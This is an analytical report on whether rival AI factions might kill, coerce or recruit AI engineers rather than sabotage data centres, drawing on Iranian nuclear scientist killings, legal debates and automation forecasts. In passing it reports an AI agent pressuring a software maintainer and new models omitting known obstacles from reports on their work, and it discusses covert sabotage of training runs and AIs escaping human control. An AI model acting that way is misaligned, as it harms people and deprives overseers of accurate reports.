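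In an April 2026 Fox News report, *Slain Iranian nuclear scientists raises alarm over uranium, expertise reaching black market*, the former CIA analyst Jim Lamson said that Iran would replace the managers and scientists it had lost but would struggle to replace what they knew. He added that outsiders can see the damage and count the dead far more easily than they can judge what Iran can still do.

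By late 2026, analysts still described Iran's nuclear programme as delayed by the attacks but not ended. *Dismantle, weaponize, or rebuild* (Azodi, 2026) argues that the strikes severely reduced Iran's capacity to enrich uranium but left its scientific expertise, industrial capacity and political motives in place. In *The threat from Isfahan* (Cohen, 2026), the Israeli nuclear expert Ephraim Asculai calls the delay significant but warns that Iran has the resources to rebuild. Neither source separates the effect of killing scientists from the effect of the bombing.

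### Frightening the people who remain

Attacks on scientists can slow a programme even if every post is filled, because the survivors and possible recruits have to decide whether the work is worth the danger. During the June 2025 war, Israel used social media to warn a far larger group of scientists that they would die if they worked on nuclear weapons, and it offered rewards to informants. The Institute expects anyone now considering joining to worry about the risk to their family and that a colleague might expose the whole project.

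In 2026 the threat extended to more junior people. Salem and Shalev report that Israel appeared to be killing even low-level figures, and an Israeli security source told them that people who could replace the dead were also targets. An attacker who kills potential replacements is trying to lengthen the time it takes to replace the dead.

It is unclear whether fear has kept anyone away from the programme. Lamson thinks it could make successors less willing to take part. A former Israeli intelligence officer quoted by Avaz says the survivors saw what happened to their colleagues but remained as determined as before to support the regime. Neither Lamson nor the officer can interview the scientists. Fear may also have most affected students who chose another field, and they would not appear in any count of the programme's staff.

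An attack can do further damage by making a government suspect its own scientists. Avaz reports that Iran executed one of its nuclear scientists after accusing him of giving Israel information that helped it kill his colleagues. Whether or not he was guilty, the programme lost another expert, and the remaining scientists had a new reason to be careful about what they shared. That caution makes tacit knowledge harder to pass on.

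Fear of attack can also make a government want the weapon more. Hindustan Times' *Iran nuclear program* cites a March 2026 Reuters report that Iranian hardliners were increasingly calling for a bomb. The killing of scientists cannot be the only reason, since the supreme leader had died and the country was at war. Iran might also seek expertise abroad. Padovan writes that scientists connected to SPND had already made at least two secret visits to Russian institutions in 2024, and she expects the campaign against Iran's own experts to encourage more of this.

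The attacker may also lose people it would later want to work with. Hecker and Milani argue in *Stop killing Iranian nuclear scientists* that the world needs these experts to help manage nuclear risks. For AI factions, the equivalent might be the engineers who could verify a ceasefire or shut down an out-of-control system.

### Researchers who died or lost their posts for other reasons

Economists study sudden deaths, such as those from heart attacks, because nobody plans them to disrupt research. They compare the dead researchers' colleagues with similar people who lost no one, and treat the difference as the effect of the loss. This avoids the main problem with the nuclear cases, where the attackers chose whom to kill and did other damage at the same time.

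*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) studied 112 eminent academics who died early and unexpectedly. After the deaths, their collaborators' publication rate, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 percent and did not recover. If a star had 20 equally productive collaborators, that drop would equal the output of 1 to 1.6 of them, in addition to the loss of the star's own work.

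The loss depended more on shared ideas than on shared workplaces or friendships. An early version of the study, covering 8,220 co-authors, found that output fell most for the collaborators whose research overlapped most with the star's, according to MIT News. *Peer Effects in Science* (2012), economist Fabian Waldinger's study of the Nazi government's dismissal of scientists, found no evidence that losing good colleagues in their own department made those who stayed less productive. Killing one researcher would therefore probably not disrupt a whole faction unless many of its other researchers depended on that person's particular ideas.

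A scientist's death can even help the field. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin examined the fields of 452 life scientists who died at the height of their abilities. The dead scientists' collaborators published far fewer papers in those fields, but other researchers published about 8 percent more, and their additional papers were especially likely to become highly cited. A later study, *Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse* (2023), allows for this pattern in its analysis of citations. In open science, newcomers can read the dead scientist's papers and take the work in another direction. A secret project has no such outsiders, so the effect of a death there would be closer to the drop in publications among collaborators. Still, the death of a research lead who had blocked promising ideas might leave colleagues inside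 the project freer to try them.

Commercial inventors are a closer match for AI engineers. In *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (2018), Xavier Jaravel, Neviana Petkova and Alex Bell used American tax and patent records from 1996 to 2012 to measure how an inventor's early death affected co-inventors. Eight years later, the co-inventors earned about 4 percent less than they otherwise would have, and their patents, weighted by citations, were down by about 15 percent. The effect came mainly from close-knit teams, whose members had become better at working together over the years. A new hire could not replace that shared experience. But because the loss grows over eight years, it would matter little in a one-year war.

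Waldinger's *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016) compares the loss of people with the loss of buildings, which isn't possible with the Iranian evidence. Starting in 1933, the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from universities, and Allied bombing later destroyed university buildings. Both affected some science departments much more than others, for reasons largely unrelated to the quality of their research. Losing 10 percent of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations for decades, while losing 10 percent of its buildings reduced it by 0.05 standard deviations, and only temporarily. (A standard deviation is roughly the typical gap between a department and the average.) Departments that lost star scientists did especially badly, because stars attract other good scientists.

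This is the best evidence that experts can be harder to replace than equipment. It does not show that the same holds for AI, since a mathematician can work without a lecture hall, while an AI researcher needs chips to run experiments. Unlike killings, the dismissals also benefited other countries, including Germany's enemies in the war, because many of the scientists went abroad.

### Differences between nuclear and AI programmes

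Small groups of experts and secrecy made the Iranian programme vulnerable, and AI developers may share both features. A company that lets only a few people see how its best model was trained protects itself from spies, but fewer people could continue the work if those few died. Secrecy also makes it harder for a rival to identify them. Naming deputies, as Iran reportedly did, would reduce the damage from their deaths without revealing the training methods to the whole company.

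A faction that lost its researchers would still have its existing AI systems, because it can copy their weights. Its position would be closer to that of Germany in 1943, which had already flown a rocket, than to that of a country that has never built a bomb. Killing engineers could slow development of the next system but would do little to weaken the current one in battle.

Delays do more damage in AI because rivals move faster. Cunningham and colleagues cite a worldwide doubling time of seven months for compute. At that pace, a rival's compute would grow by about 80 percent during a six-month delay like the one American intelligence attributed to the June 2025 attacks.

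Fast progress also makes experience go out of date. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) examines how researchers fared as deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems, took over their field. Teams whose members had worked together longer published less and had less impact, which suggests that they adapted less easily. Scientists who persisted with their existing research did publish more papers after 2013, but the pattern for impact was different. These findings are associations, and the study is not about deaths, but they suggest that losing its oldest experts would hurt an AI faction less than it hurt Iran, since what those experts learned twenty years ago may no longer be useful.

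Iran could replace its scientists only with other people, who needed years of training and had reason to be afraid. An AI faction could give part of the work to AI systems, and threats against engineers would not discourage those systems. It might also have an equivalent of the simpler bomb. If the researchers who could invent a better training method were dead, the faction could spend more compute on a method it already knew, provided it had the chips.

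Any delay would also be temporary, so an attacker who wanted a lasting effect would have to attack again. Israel bombed a suspected recovery site within about nine months of the first war. If a faction could replace its specialists with AI in two months, its rival would have to strike far more often.

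## Whether a faction would attack people rather than machines

Even when losing an engineer would badly slow a faction, its rival may have better options than killing the engineer. It could sabotage software, bomb data centres or power plants, steal weights, or persuade or force the engineer to work for it. The best-known strategy for sabotaging AI projects targets machines and data rather than engineers' lives. The laws of war also protect most engineers, though lawyers disagree about people whose work is critical to a war, and an AI faction might ignore the law.

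### The targets in a strategy of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival gain total dominance through superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers don't attack each other because each could destroy the other in return.

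Their example of an escalation ladder has five steps:

1. Spying on a developer's messages, staff devices and buildings.
2. Covert sabotage, such as stealing weights, quietly spoiling training runs or making chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, and deleting code.
4. Physical attacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
5. Attacks on many data centres at once, or threats to things unrelated to AI.

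None of these steps is an attack on engineers themselves. In this strategy, spies find out what a developer's scientists are working on, and well-placed or extorted insiders tamper with weights, training data or chip factories.

Hendrycks and colleagues do not explain why they leave out killing, but their account of covert sabotage suggests a reason. The outcome of a training run is hard to predict even when nothing is wrong, so a developer may never learn that somebody spoiled it, whereas the murder of an engineer is much harder to overlook. They also think physical attacks on data centres are probably unnecessary, and if so, killing engineers probably is too.

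The timing of the sabotage may also matter. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, say that disruption would clearly be warranted once a huge fleet of AI systems was designing the next generation without people. Killing researchers at that stage would not stop the project, because they would no longer be doing the research. If a state acted earlier, to prevent a project from reaching that stage, people would still be doing part of the work.

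The strategy is only weak evidence that states would leave engineers alone. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American action to stop Iran's nuclear development, and Israel's campaign against that programme killed scientists as well as destroying equipment. Writers who present sabotage as a stable alternative to war also have a reason not to recommend assassination.

### What a rival would lose from each attack

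Attacks on machines might not achieve much. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney point out that a state can rebuild a data centre or move training to another one. Developers may also learn to spread training across many sites, which would leave no single building worth destroying. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that advanced AI still needs hardware worth billions of dollars, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. They add that most labs have lax security and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

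Neither side of this debate considers killing engineers, but an example shows how it might compare. Suppose a faction needs another 100 days to finish a new model and divides the work equally among three data centres. If a rival destroys one of them, the remaining work takes 150 days, which is 50 days longer. If the rival instead corrupts the work and nobody notices for 40 days, the faction must return to its last good copy and loses those 40 days, but it keeps all its chips.

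Losing one of the 20 specialists from the earlier example slows the work by 4.5 percent, or about five days. The faction would have to lose seven at once to fall 40 days behind. With these numbers, software sabotage does far more damage than killing a specialist, and it is less likely to start a war.

A faction has more reason to attack a person rather than machines if only one engineer on the other side can work out why a training run is failing. Without that engineer, sabotage they would have caught in two days might continue for 40. Training a second person or an AI system to find such faults would prevent most of the extra 38 days of disruption.

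An attacker might also target people if its rival's advantage came from ideas. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, warns that counting chips and data centres can miss progress from better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data. In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials, partly because it had needed much less infrastructure than leading American models. If only a few people understand the method that gives a faction its lead, destroying a data centre would leave it intact. But killing those people would deprive the faction of the method only if it had not yet recorded the method or taught it to an AI system.

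Stealing weights differs from the other attacks because the victim keeps its own copy. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, and could stay competitive that way. A commenter on their article argues that theft is a form of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two countries. A faction that expected to keep stealing its rival's models would have a reason to spare the rival's engineers, since it would benefit from their next model too.

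The main options compare roughly as follows:

| Attack | What the rival loses | What limits the damage | What the attacker risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotaging software | Days or months of training | Early detection and clean copies | Losing its secret access |
| Striking data centres or power | Chips, buildings or electricity | Spare capacity elsewhere | Open war and dead bystanders |
| Stealing weights | Part of its lead | The next model, which makes the stolen one outdated | Exposing its spies |
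| Recruiting or coercing an engineer | Skills, secrets or control of its systems | Shared knowledge and approvals that need two people | Trusting a double agent |
| Killing an engineer | Skills, until someone replaces them | Deputies, records and AI that can do the work | Retaliation, and the loss of a possible recruit |

Wildeford and Delaney consider escalation the biggest problem with sabotage. In 2018, the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. Wildeford and Delaney expect the reaction to a missile attack on a data centre to be even worse, so an attacker might see killing one engineer as less provocative. However, an undetected software attack provokes no reaction. Wildeford and Delaney also expect advanced AI to be able to copy another country's coding style, so even if the victim detected a software attack, it might retaliate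 against somebody else.

A faction would have the strongest reason to attack people if it could not get into its rival's networks, had no weapons that could reach the data centres, and knew of a specialist whom nobody could quickly replace. A small faction fighting a large one could meet all three conditions, but it would also suffer most from retaliation.

### The 2026 strikes on commercial data centres

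The Iranian strikes on Amazon in March 2026 are a test of how much an attacker can achieve by hitting machines. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that they knocked out two of the three zones (separate groups of data centres) in Amazon's United Arab Emirates region. In the week of the strikes, AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) described the disruption as localised and limited.

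The physical damage lasted much longer. *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported in September that Amazon data centres in the Emirates and Bahrain were still offline. Amazon gave no date for their recovery, according to *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* (Tom's Hardware).

Amazon's customers could move their work because the company runs data centres in 39 regions. An AI faction might not have the spare capacity to do the same. Suppose it has three equal data centres and uses 60 percent of the chips in each. If it loses one, the other two can take over all the work. But if it was using 95 percent of its chips, the other two can do only about 70 percent of the work. A faction in a close race would probably use nearly every chip it had, so a strike that mildly inconvenienced Amazon's customers could delay it for months.

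The strikes are weaker evidence of whether attackers prefer machines to people. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, suggests that Iran wanted to scare investors away from the Gulf, disrupt daily life and perhaps learn how its enemies used the sites. It does not discuss slowing AI research as a motive, and it considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the American or Israeli military used the sites. The Intercept (2026) reports that nobody knows whether the attacks hindered either military's use of AI.

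Iran evidently thought such targets were worth hitting again. *Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (Pattanaik, 2026) describes another attack around the beginning of April. *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that Iran claimed in July to have destroyed the hub with cruise missiles, though Iran, as the attacker, is a poor source on the extent of the damage.

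A well-armed attacker may not have to choose between machines and people. According to RUSI, an Iranian news agency published a list of "legitimate targets" after the first strikes that included American technology companies' offices as well as their infrastructure. A missile that hits an office kills whoever is working there, whether or not the attacker was targeting them. SMEX cites reports that American and Israeli forces struck at least two data centres in Tehran. Israel also killed nuclear scientists during the same war.

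Better protection for machines could make people more attractive targets. Tom's Hardware reports that the United Arab Emirates is considering underground data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that these take three to five times as long to build as ordinary data centres, and doubt that they would keep out hackers or treacherous insiders. But if burying the chips did protect them, engineers would become easier targets by comparison, because they would still live above ground.

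Hendrycks and colleagues propose putting large data centres in remote places, as the nuclear powers did with missile silos, so that attacks on them would not endanger cities. That would protect the public but not the people who maintain the chips, who would have to live nearby.

### Recruiting, coercing and capturing engineers

Killing an engineer takes a skill away from a rival, while recruiting one also gives it to the recruiter. In a race,

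value of recruiting = what the rival loses + what the recruiter gains − cost.

Suppose losing a specialist would delay a rival by five weeks, and recruiting that specialist would save a faction five weeks. Recruiting would then improve the faction's position relative to the rival by ten weeks, twice as much as killing the specialist would. The gain would usually be smaller, because some of what an engineer knows applies only to the former employer's systems.

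An attacker has less reason to recruit a rival's specialist rather than kill them if it is further ahead in automation than the rival. If the attacker's AI can do the specialist's work, the attacker gains nothing from the specialist's skills, but the rival would still suffer from losing them. Recruiting and killing would then be about equally valuable, and the attacker would choose whichever was easier or safer. An engineer might therefore be in more danger from a rival with better AI than from one that still needed people.

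A faction may gain more from coercing an insider than from recruiting or killing one. Hendrycks and colleagues describe extorted insiders as one route to covert sabotage, and such a person can go on working for the attacker for months. If a keyholder dies, a successor might take over the same day with new passwords, but an attacker who secretly controls the keyholder has access until someone finds out. The insider's value to the attacker comes from access rather than skill, so it could last long after AI had surpassed the person at research.

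AI systems might also apply the pressure themselves. The UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that an AI agent had pressured a software maintainer, a person who decides which changes go into a program. This requires no robots or soldiers, so a faction could do it long before it could physically attack anyone.

How easily an attacker can use insiders depends on the rival's security. Arnold thinks Chinese labs are probably much harder to infiltrate than Western ones because of their close ties to a government with broad surveillance powers. A faction that closed its networks and screened its staff but didn't guard them at home could leave violence as its rival's most promising option. Requiring two people to approve every important change would be a better defence, because it makes coercing either of them less useful and, if each has a deputy, doesn't make killing one more useful.

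Capturing an engineer by force can bring the same benefits as recruiting, with many of the risks of killing. The captive may refuse to work, work badly or give false information. Capture is also usually illegal. In a guide to the laws of war in the 2026 conflict, Human Rights Watch lists hostage-taking as a war crime and says an occupying power may intern protected civilians only for "imperative reasons of security". Wanting an engineer's expertise is not such a reason.

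### When a civilian scientist loses legal protection

The laws of war forbid deliberate attacks on civilians. A civilian loses this protection only while taking a direct part in hostilities, so a civilian engineer's legal position depends on whether engineering work counts. But an enemy may attack members of the armed forces at any time, whatever their job, unless they have surrendered or can no longer fight. An engineer who joins the military would remain a lawful target even after AI had taken over all the work.

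The International Committee of the Red Cross spent five years discussing the meaning of direct participation with experts, then published its own interpretation in 2009. One of the experts, the legal scholar Michael Schmitt, explains it in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Scientists and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025). An act counts as direct participation only if it meets all three of these conditions:

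- **Threshold of harm.** The act is likely to damage one side's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that the law protects from direct attack.
- **Direct causation.** The act causes the harm directly, or is an integral part of a military operation that does.
- **Belligerent nexus.** The purpose of the act is to cause this harm in support of one side and against another.

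An engineer who repairs a drone's targeting software during a battle would probably meet all three conditions. A researcher who makes a general-purpose AI model better at reasoning would probably not, even if an army later used the model. Schmitt writes that research that merely turns out to help a weapons programme does not meet the third condition. A scientist who knows the work is for a weapon does meet it, even if forced to take part.

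The main disagreement is about direct causation. The Red Cross holds that the act must cause the harm in one step, so scientific research and weapons design are too indirect unless they are an integral part of a specific military operation. The experts agreed that even munitions factory workers are not direct participants and keep their protection on the way to work.

But according to a footnote in the Red Cross guidance, some of the experts doubted whether scientists could keep their protection in extreme cases. They gave the example of nuclear weapons experts in the Second World War, whose knowledge might have decided its outcome.

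Hays Parks, a lawyer for the US Army, argued that some people's work had become so critical to military success that they were civilians "in name and garb only" and should not be protected from attack. He distinguished the general war effort, which includes most factory work, from the military effort, which includes the work of scientists developing radar or rockets. As a rule of thumb, he suggested that a person might be a lawful target if the government had excused them from military service because their civilian job was worth more to the war.

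Schmitt's own test is similar. He asks how critical a person's act is to the use of force against the enemy. He and other experts with military experience were thinking of people who made roadside bombs, often close to where the bombs would soon explode. He also argued in 2005 that doubtful cases should count as direct participation, partly because this would encourage civilians to stay away from the fighting.

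Most scholars appear to side with the Red Cross. Völkerrechtsblog's *Beyond the Reactor* (2025), by two researchers at Ruhr University Bochum, calls the American position a minority view and concludes that deliberately killing civilian nuclear scientists is a war crime. Schmitt leans towards thinking that Israel's attacks on Iranian scientists in June 2025 were lawful, but says he lacks enough facts to be sure.

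### How automation would change that protection

Under the Red Cross reading, automation would not change a researcher's protection, because research is more than one step away from the harm whether 100 people can do it or only one can.

Under the reading that Parks and Schmitt favour, engineers' legal protection would weaken as fewer people did more of the work. An attacker could hardly describe any one of 100 interchangeable engineers as critical to a war, but it could more plausibly say so of one of 20 specialists. The law would therefore protect engineers least when a rival had the most to gain from attacking them. Once AI could do all the work, losing a specialist would not delay the faction, and that specialist's protection would return.

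Evidence that an engineer is important would then make them more likely to be judged a lawful target, as well as more likely to be attacked. If a government excused AI specialists from conscription, they might be lawful targets under Parks's rule of thumb. An enemy could use a company's list of irreplaceable staff, written to decide who needs a bodyguard, to identify targets and to argue that attacking them was lawful.

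Even for Schmitt, a scientist would not lose protection just for being hard to replace. He would also ask how advanced the weapons programme is, how much the weapon would change the war, and whether the scientist belongs to the programme or does general research that it happens to use. A research lead who improves a model for office work would probably stay protected under his test, even if nobody else could do the job.

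Keyholders could have less legal protection than researchers. Someone who approves a particular strike by an AI-controlled weapon is taking part in a specific military operation, so they could lose protection under either reading. If automation left final approval as the only human task in a war, the few people still involved would be among those the law protects least.

Attacks on data centres are often easier to justify than attacks on engineers. The UN disarmament institute's *Clouds of war* explains that a data centre serving both civilians and the military may be a lawful target if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. Even then, the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive. Human Rights Watch considers an attack on a data centre likely to be unlawful if the attack threatens people's water, medical care or electricity.

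These rules make shared commercial sites hard to attack lawfully. RUSI points out that an attacker cannot reliably tell whether the enemy's military uses a commercial data centre, and cloud providers can move work between sites. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) warns that such strikes risk being indiscriminate.

A data centre that ran only a faction's military AI would be a much clearer target. A rival that obeyed the law would usually attack that building before attacking the engineers who designed the AI. But the attack could still lawfully kill engineers inside, if the rival took all feasible precautions and the deaths were not excessive compared with the military advantage.

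### Whether AI factions would respect limits in war

The laws of war restrain armies partly because each side expects the other to hold back too. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, examines how this might fail in a war between AI systems and people. He compares limited war, in which both sides avoid certain targets, with total war, in which each tries to disable the other completely. His example gives each side the following payoffs, depending on what the other does:

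| | Rival fights a limited war | Rival fights a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Fight a limited war | 0.4 | 0 |
| Fight a total war | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Restraint is the best choice if the rival is restrained, and total war is the best choice if it is not. Let p be the probability that the rival keeps to the limits. Restraint then pays if

0.4p > 0.3p + 0.1(1 − p),

which is true whenever p is above 0.5. Each side therefore has to think that the other is more likely than not to hold back.

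Goldstein argues that this confidence depends on focal points, lines that both sides recognise without negotiating them, such as a coastline or the distinctions between nuclear and conventional weapons and between soldiers and civilians. Many of these lines work because both sides have the same kind of thing to lose. AI systems may have no civilians or cities, so people would have nothing similar that they could offer to spare in return for their own safety.

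A war between two AI factions that both include people would be more symmetrical. As long as each faction depends on its own engineers, each can offer to spare the other's. But if one faction automated its research first, it would no longer need its engineers, so its rival could not deter it by threatening them. The rival might still rely on 20 specialists.

One of Goldstein's remedies could help protect engineers. It adapts a 1955 proposal by the physicist Leo Szilard that states publish "price lists" of what they would do in return for particular attacks. In Goldstein's version, each human city might correspond to a cluster of AI chips. A faction could similarly announce which of its rival's data centres it would destroy if the rival killed any of the faction's engineers. An automated rival would have to take that threat seriously, because it would need the data centre even if it no longer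 needed people.

A faction's threat to retaliate for the killing of its engineers works only if it can tell who killed them. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that their form of deterrence avoids this problem, because the prospect of sabotage can discourage a dangerous project whoever the saboteur is. Retaliating against the wrong faction for an engineer's death, however, would start another war and leave the killer unpunished.

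Speed could also weaken restraint. Goldstein notes that AI systems may make decisions very quickly, which would force people to do the same, and that faster decisions lead to more mistakes. A faction that chose its targets within seconds might not check whether a building contained chips, engineers or both.

Experiments in which language models command armies in a simulated war can show how a particular model treats civilians. An experiment on the danger to engineers would have to vary how critical an engineer is and record whether the model becomes more willing to attack. Even then, a model that spared everyone in a simulation might behave differently when its own survival was at stake.

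Fear of punishment gives human commanders another reason to obey the law. Human Rights Watch says that courts can prosecute commanders and civilian leaders who knew or should have known about a war crime and did too little to prevent it. That threat could influence a faction whose human members still approved its attacks, but it would do little to deter an AI system that had escaped human control, because no court could arrest it.

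## How the answer changes as AI research is automated

Automation will probably make a few engineers more attractive targets at first, then leave almost all engineers with no military value. The danger in the first period depends on how long it lasts and how many people can do the work that AI still cannot. Forecasts of when that period will end moved by a year or more during 2026.

### Four stages

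The process has roughly four stages. In the assistance stage, AI helps researchers who still do much of the work. In the supervision stage, AI does most of the research, and a few people direct and check it. In the upkeep stage, AI does all the research while people keep the chips, power supply and buildings running. In the self-sufficient stage, AI systems and their robots do the upkeep too.

| Stage | Who matters to an attacker | How many | Replacement time | Which case fits better |
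|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance | Research leads, and engineers who understand rare faults | Few of the hundreds or thousands employed | Days or weeks for most engineers, years for some leads | Neither, for most engineers |
| Supervision | People who choose, check and approve the research | Perhaps dozens | Months or years for a person, possibly less for AI | Engineers become more valuable targets, if few can do the remaining work |
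| Upkeep | Technicians, power engineers and chip specialists | Tens of millions at first, perhaps thousands later | Hours for people who follow AI instructions, months for some specialists | Researchers are not worth attacking, but a few hardware specialists are |
| Self-sufficient | Nobody | None | None | Engineers are not worth attacking |

The figure of dozens is a guess, because no company publishes how many people can do each remaining task. The table also describes keyholders poorly, because a rule can require a person's approval long after AI has surpassed that person's skill.

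In late 2026, the leading companies appear to be between assistance and supervision. Agents at OpenAI completed an estimated 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. Part of the increase may be due to changes in which tasks researchers hand over, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

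The results varied with the type of work. Agents succeeded on their own at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35 percent of those that involved launching one, and 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. A faction could therefore be at different stages for different tasks. People who monitor training runs might lose their value to an attacker before some programmers do, even though programming looked like one of the first jobs AI would take over.

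AI is also starting to contribute ideas. The researchers who worked on pretraining (the first, general part of a model's training) credited people with every central idea for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, while another said the main idea was human but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. Infobae adds that one researcher had no confidence that people would stay ahead for long. These accounts are recollections, and people may overrate their own part in a conversation.

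Most individual engineers may already matter less than coding agents. When OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount. The question was hypothetical, and presumably few respondents imagined losing their own jobs. The result also doesn't show that a team could lose 40 percent of its members regardless of who they were.

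Checking AI models' work may be getting harder. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the two new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. A faction using such models would depend more on people who know the work well enough to notice what is missing.

The situation at Anthropic is similar. According to a co-founder's statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. But METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

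### A simple model of delay

An illustrative model shows how much a loss might cost a faction at different times:

delay = slowdown × replacement time.

The slowdown is the proportion by which the loss slows the work. The replacement time ends as soon as a person or an AI system takes over.

In the earlier example of a largely automated project, losing one of the 20 specialists slows the work by 4.5 percent. If training a successor takes six months, the faction loses about 8 days of progress. If AI learns the task after two months, the faction loses less than 3 days.

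Losing all 20 specialists would be far worse, because the work would stop until somebody could do their tasks again. A six-month replacement time would then cause a six-month delay. Suppose the rival's AI capability doubles every four months, close to the rate at which AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) expects the length of tasks AI can complete to grow. When the faction resumed work, it would be behind by a factor of

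2^(6/4) ≈ 2.8.

If AI took over after two months, the factor would be only about 1.4.

The model is useful mainly for comparing losses. A factor of 2.8 in task length doesn't mean that the rival is 2.8 times as strong in battle. The faction would keep its existing AI systems, and it could move some chips to projects that did not need the missing people.

Training more people and recording what they know would reduce both kinds of loss. If the faction trained another 20 specialists, losing one of the 40 would slow the work by 1.9 percent, or about three and a half days over six months. If good records then cut a successor's training from six months to one, the delay would fall to about 14 hours. Those records would also shorten a six-month stop to one month, leaving the faction behind by a factor of about 1.2 instead of 2.8. Having more specialists would make a stop less likely, especially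 if they worked in different places, but would not shorten it.

The danger to a specialist can rise before it falls. Suppose AI will learn a specialist's task in two years, a human successor needs six months of training, and automation gradually leaves the remaining work to fewer people:

| Time from now | Slowdown from losing the specialist | Replacement time | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 1.0% | 6 months | 1.8 days |
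| 12 months | 2.5% | 6 months | 4.6 days |
| 18 months | 4.5% | 6 months | 8.2 days |
| 22 months | 4.5% | 2 months | 2.7 days |
| 24 months | 0% | none | none |

For the first 18 months, approaching automation doesn't protect the specialist, because a human successor would be ready before the AI. The damage from losing the specialist more than quadruples over that time, then falls to zero over the next six months, so with these numbers the specialist is most worth attacking half a year before becoming irrelevant. If a successor needed two years of training, losing the specialist would already set research back about 7 days at the start and 9 days a year later, so the danger would begin sooner.

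### Forecasts of full research automation

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Humans would still supervise the system OpenAI describes, so reaching that target would not end the supervision stage. OpenAI may also miss the target, although by its own measurements it met its previous goal, the automated research intern, on time.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts several milestones. The first is an automated coder, meaning AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's August 2026 forecast relies partly on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. A simple version of the method assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals.

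Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimated that the uplift was 2, that the part above 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19. That would take about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in spring 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a faster doubling time of about three and a half months, which would shorten the wait to 15 months.

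However, the starting point is uncertain. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. If the true figure were 1.2, Kokotajlo's method would give a date about a year later.

In November, the group moved its forecasts earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given a 50 percent chance that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029.

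The change came mainly from METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Even the group's most aggressive model had given this less than a 4 percent chance by November. Their methods now give dates between February 2027 and mid-2028, several of them in the second half of 2027.

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks. Several rely on the same recent speed-up at Anthropic, and METR's estimate of the overall speed-up ranges from 1.3 to 3. The forecasters also published quickly and warn that their models may contain errors, though they doubt any would change the main conclusion.

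In August, some of the same people had allowed for much slower progress. Brendan Halstead put the chance of an automated coder at 60 percent by January 2030 and 80 percent by January 2035. He worried about obstacles that the model did not include, and that AI's reliability and judgement might improve more slowly than its technical skill. He also helped forecast the November update, so METR's evidence seems to have changed his mind considerably.

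The last few tasks could still take a long time to automate. In the discussion with Cotra, Lee recalls that Waymo's self-driving software already handled 99 percent of cases correctly ten years ago. It proved very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99 percent. AI research can tolerate more mistakes than driving, because a failed experiment rarely hurts anyone. But a few people might keep approving the longest training runs for years after AI had taken over everything else.

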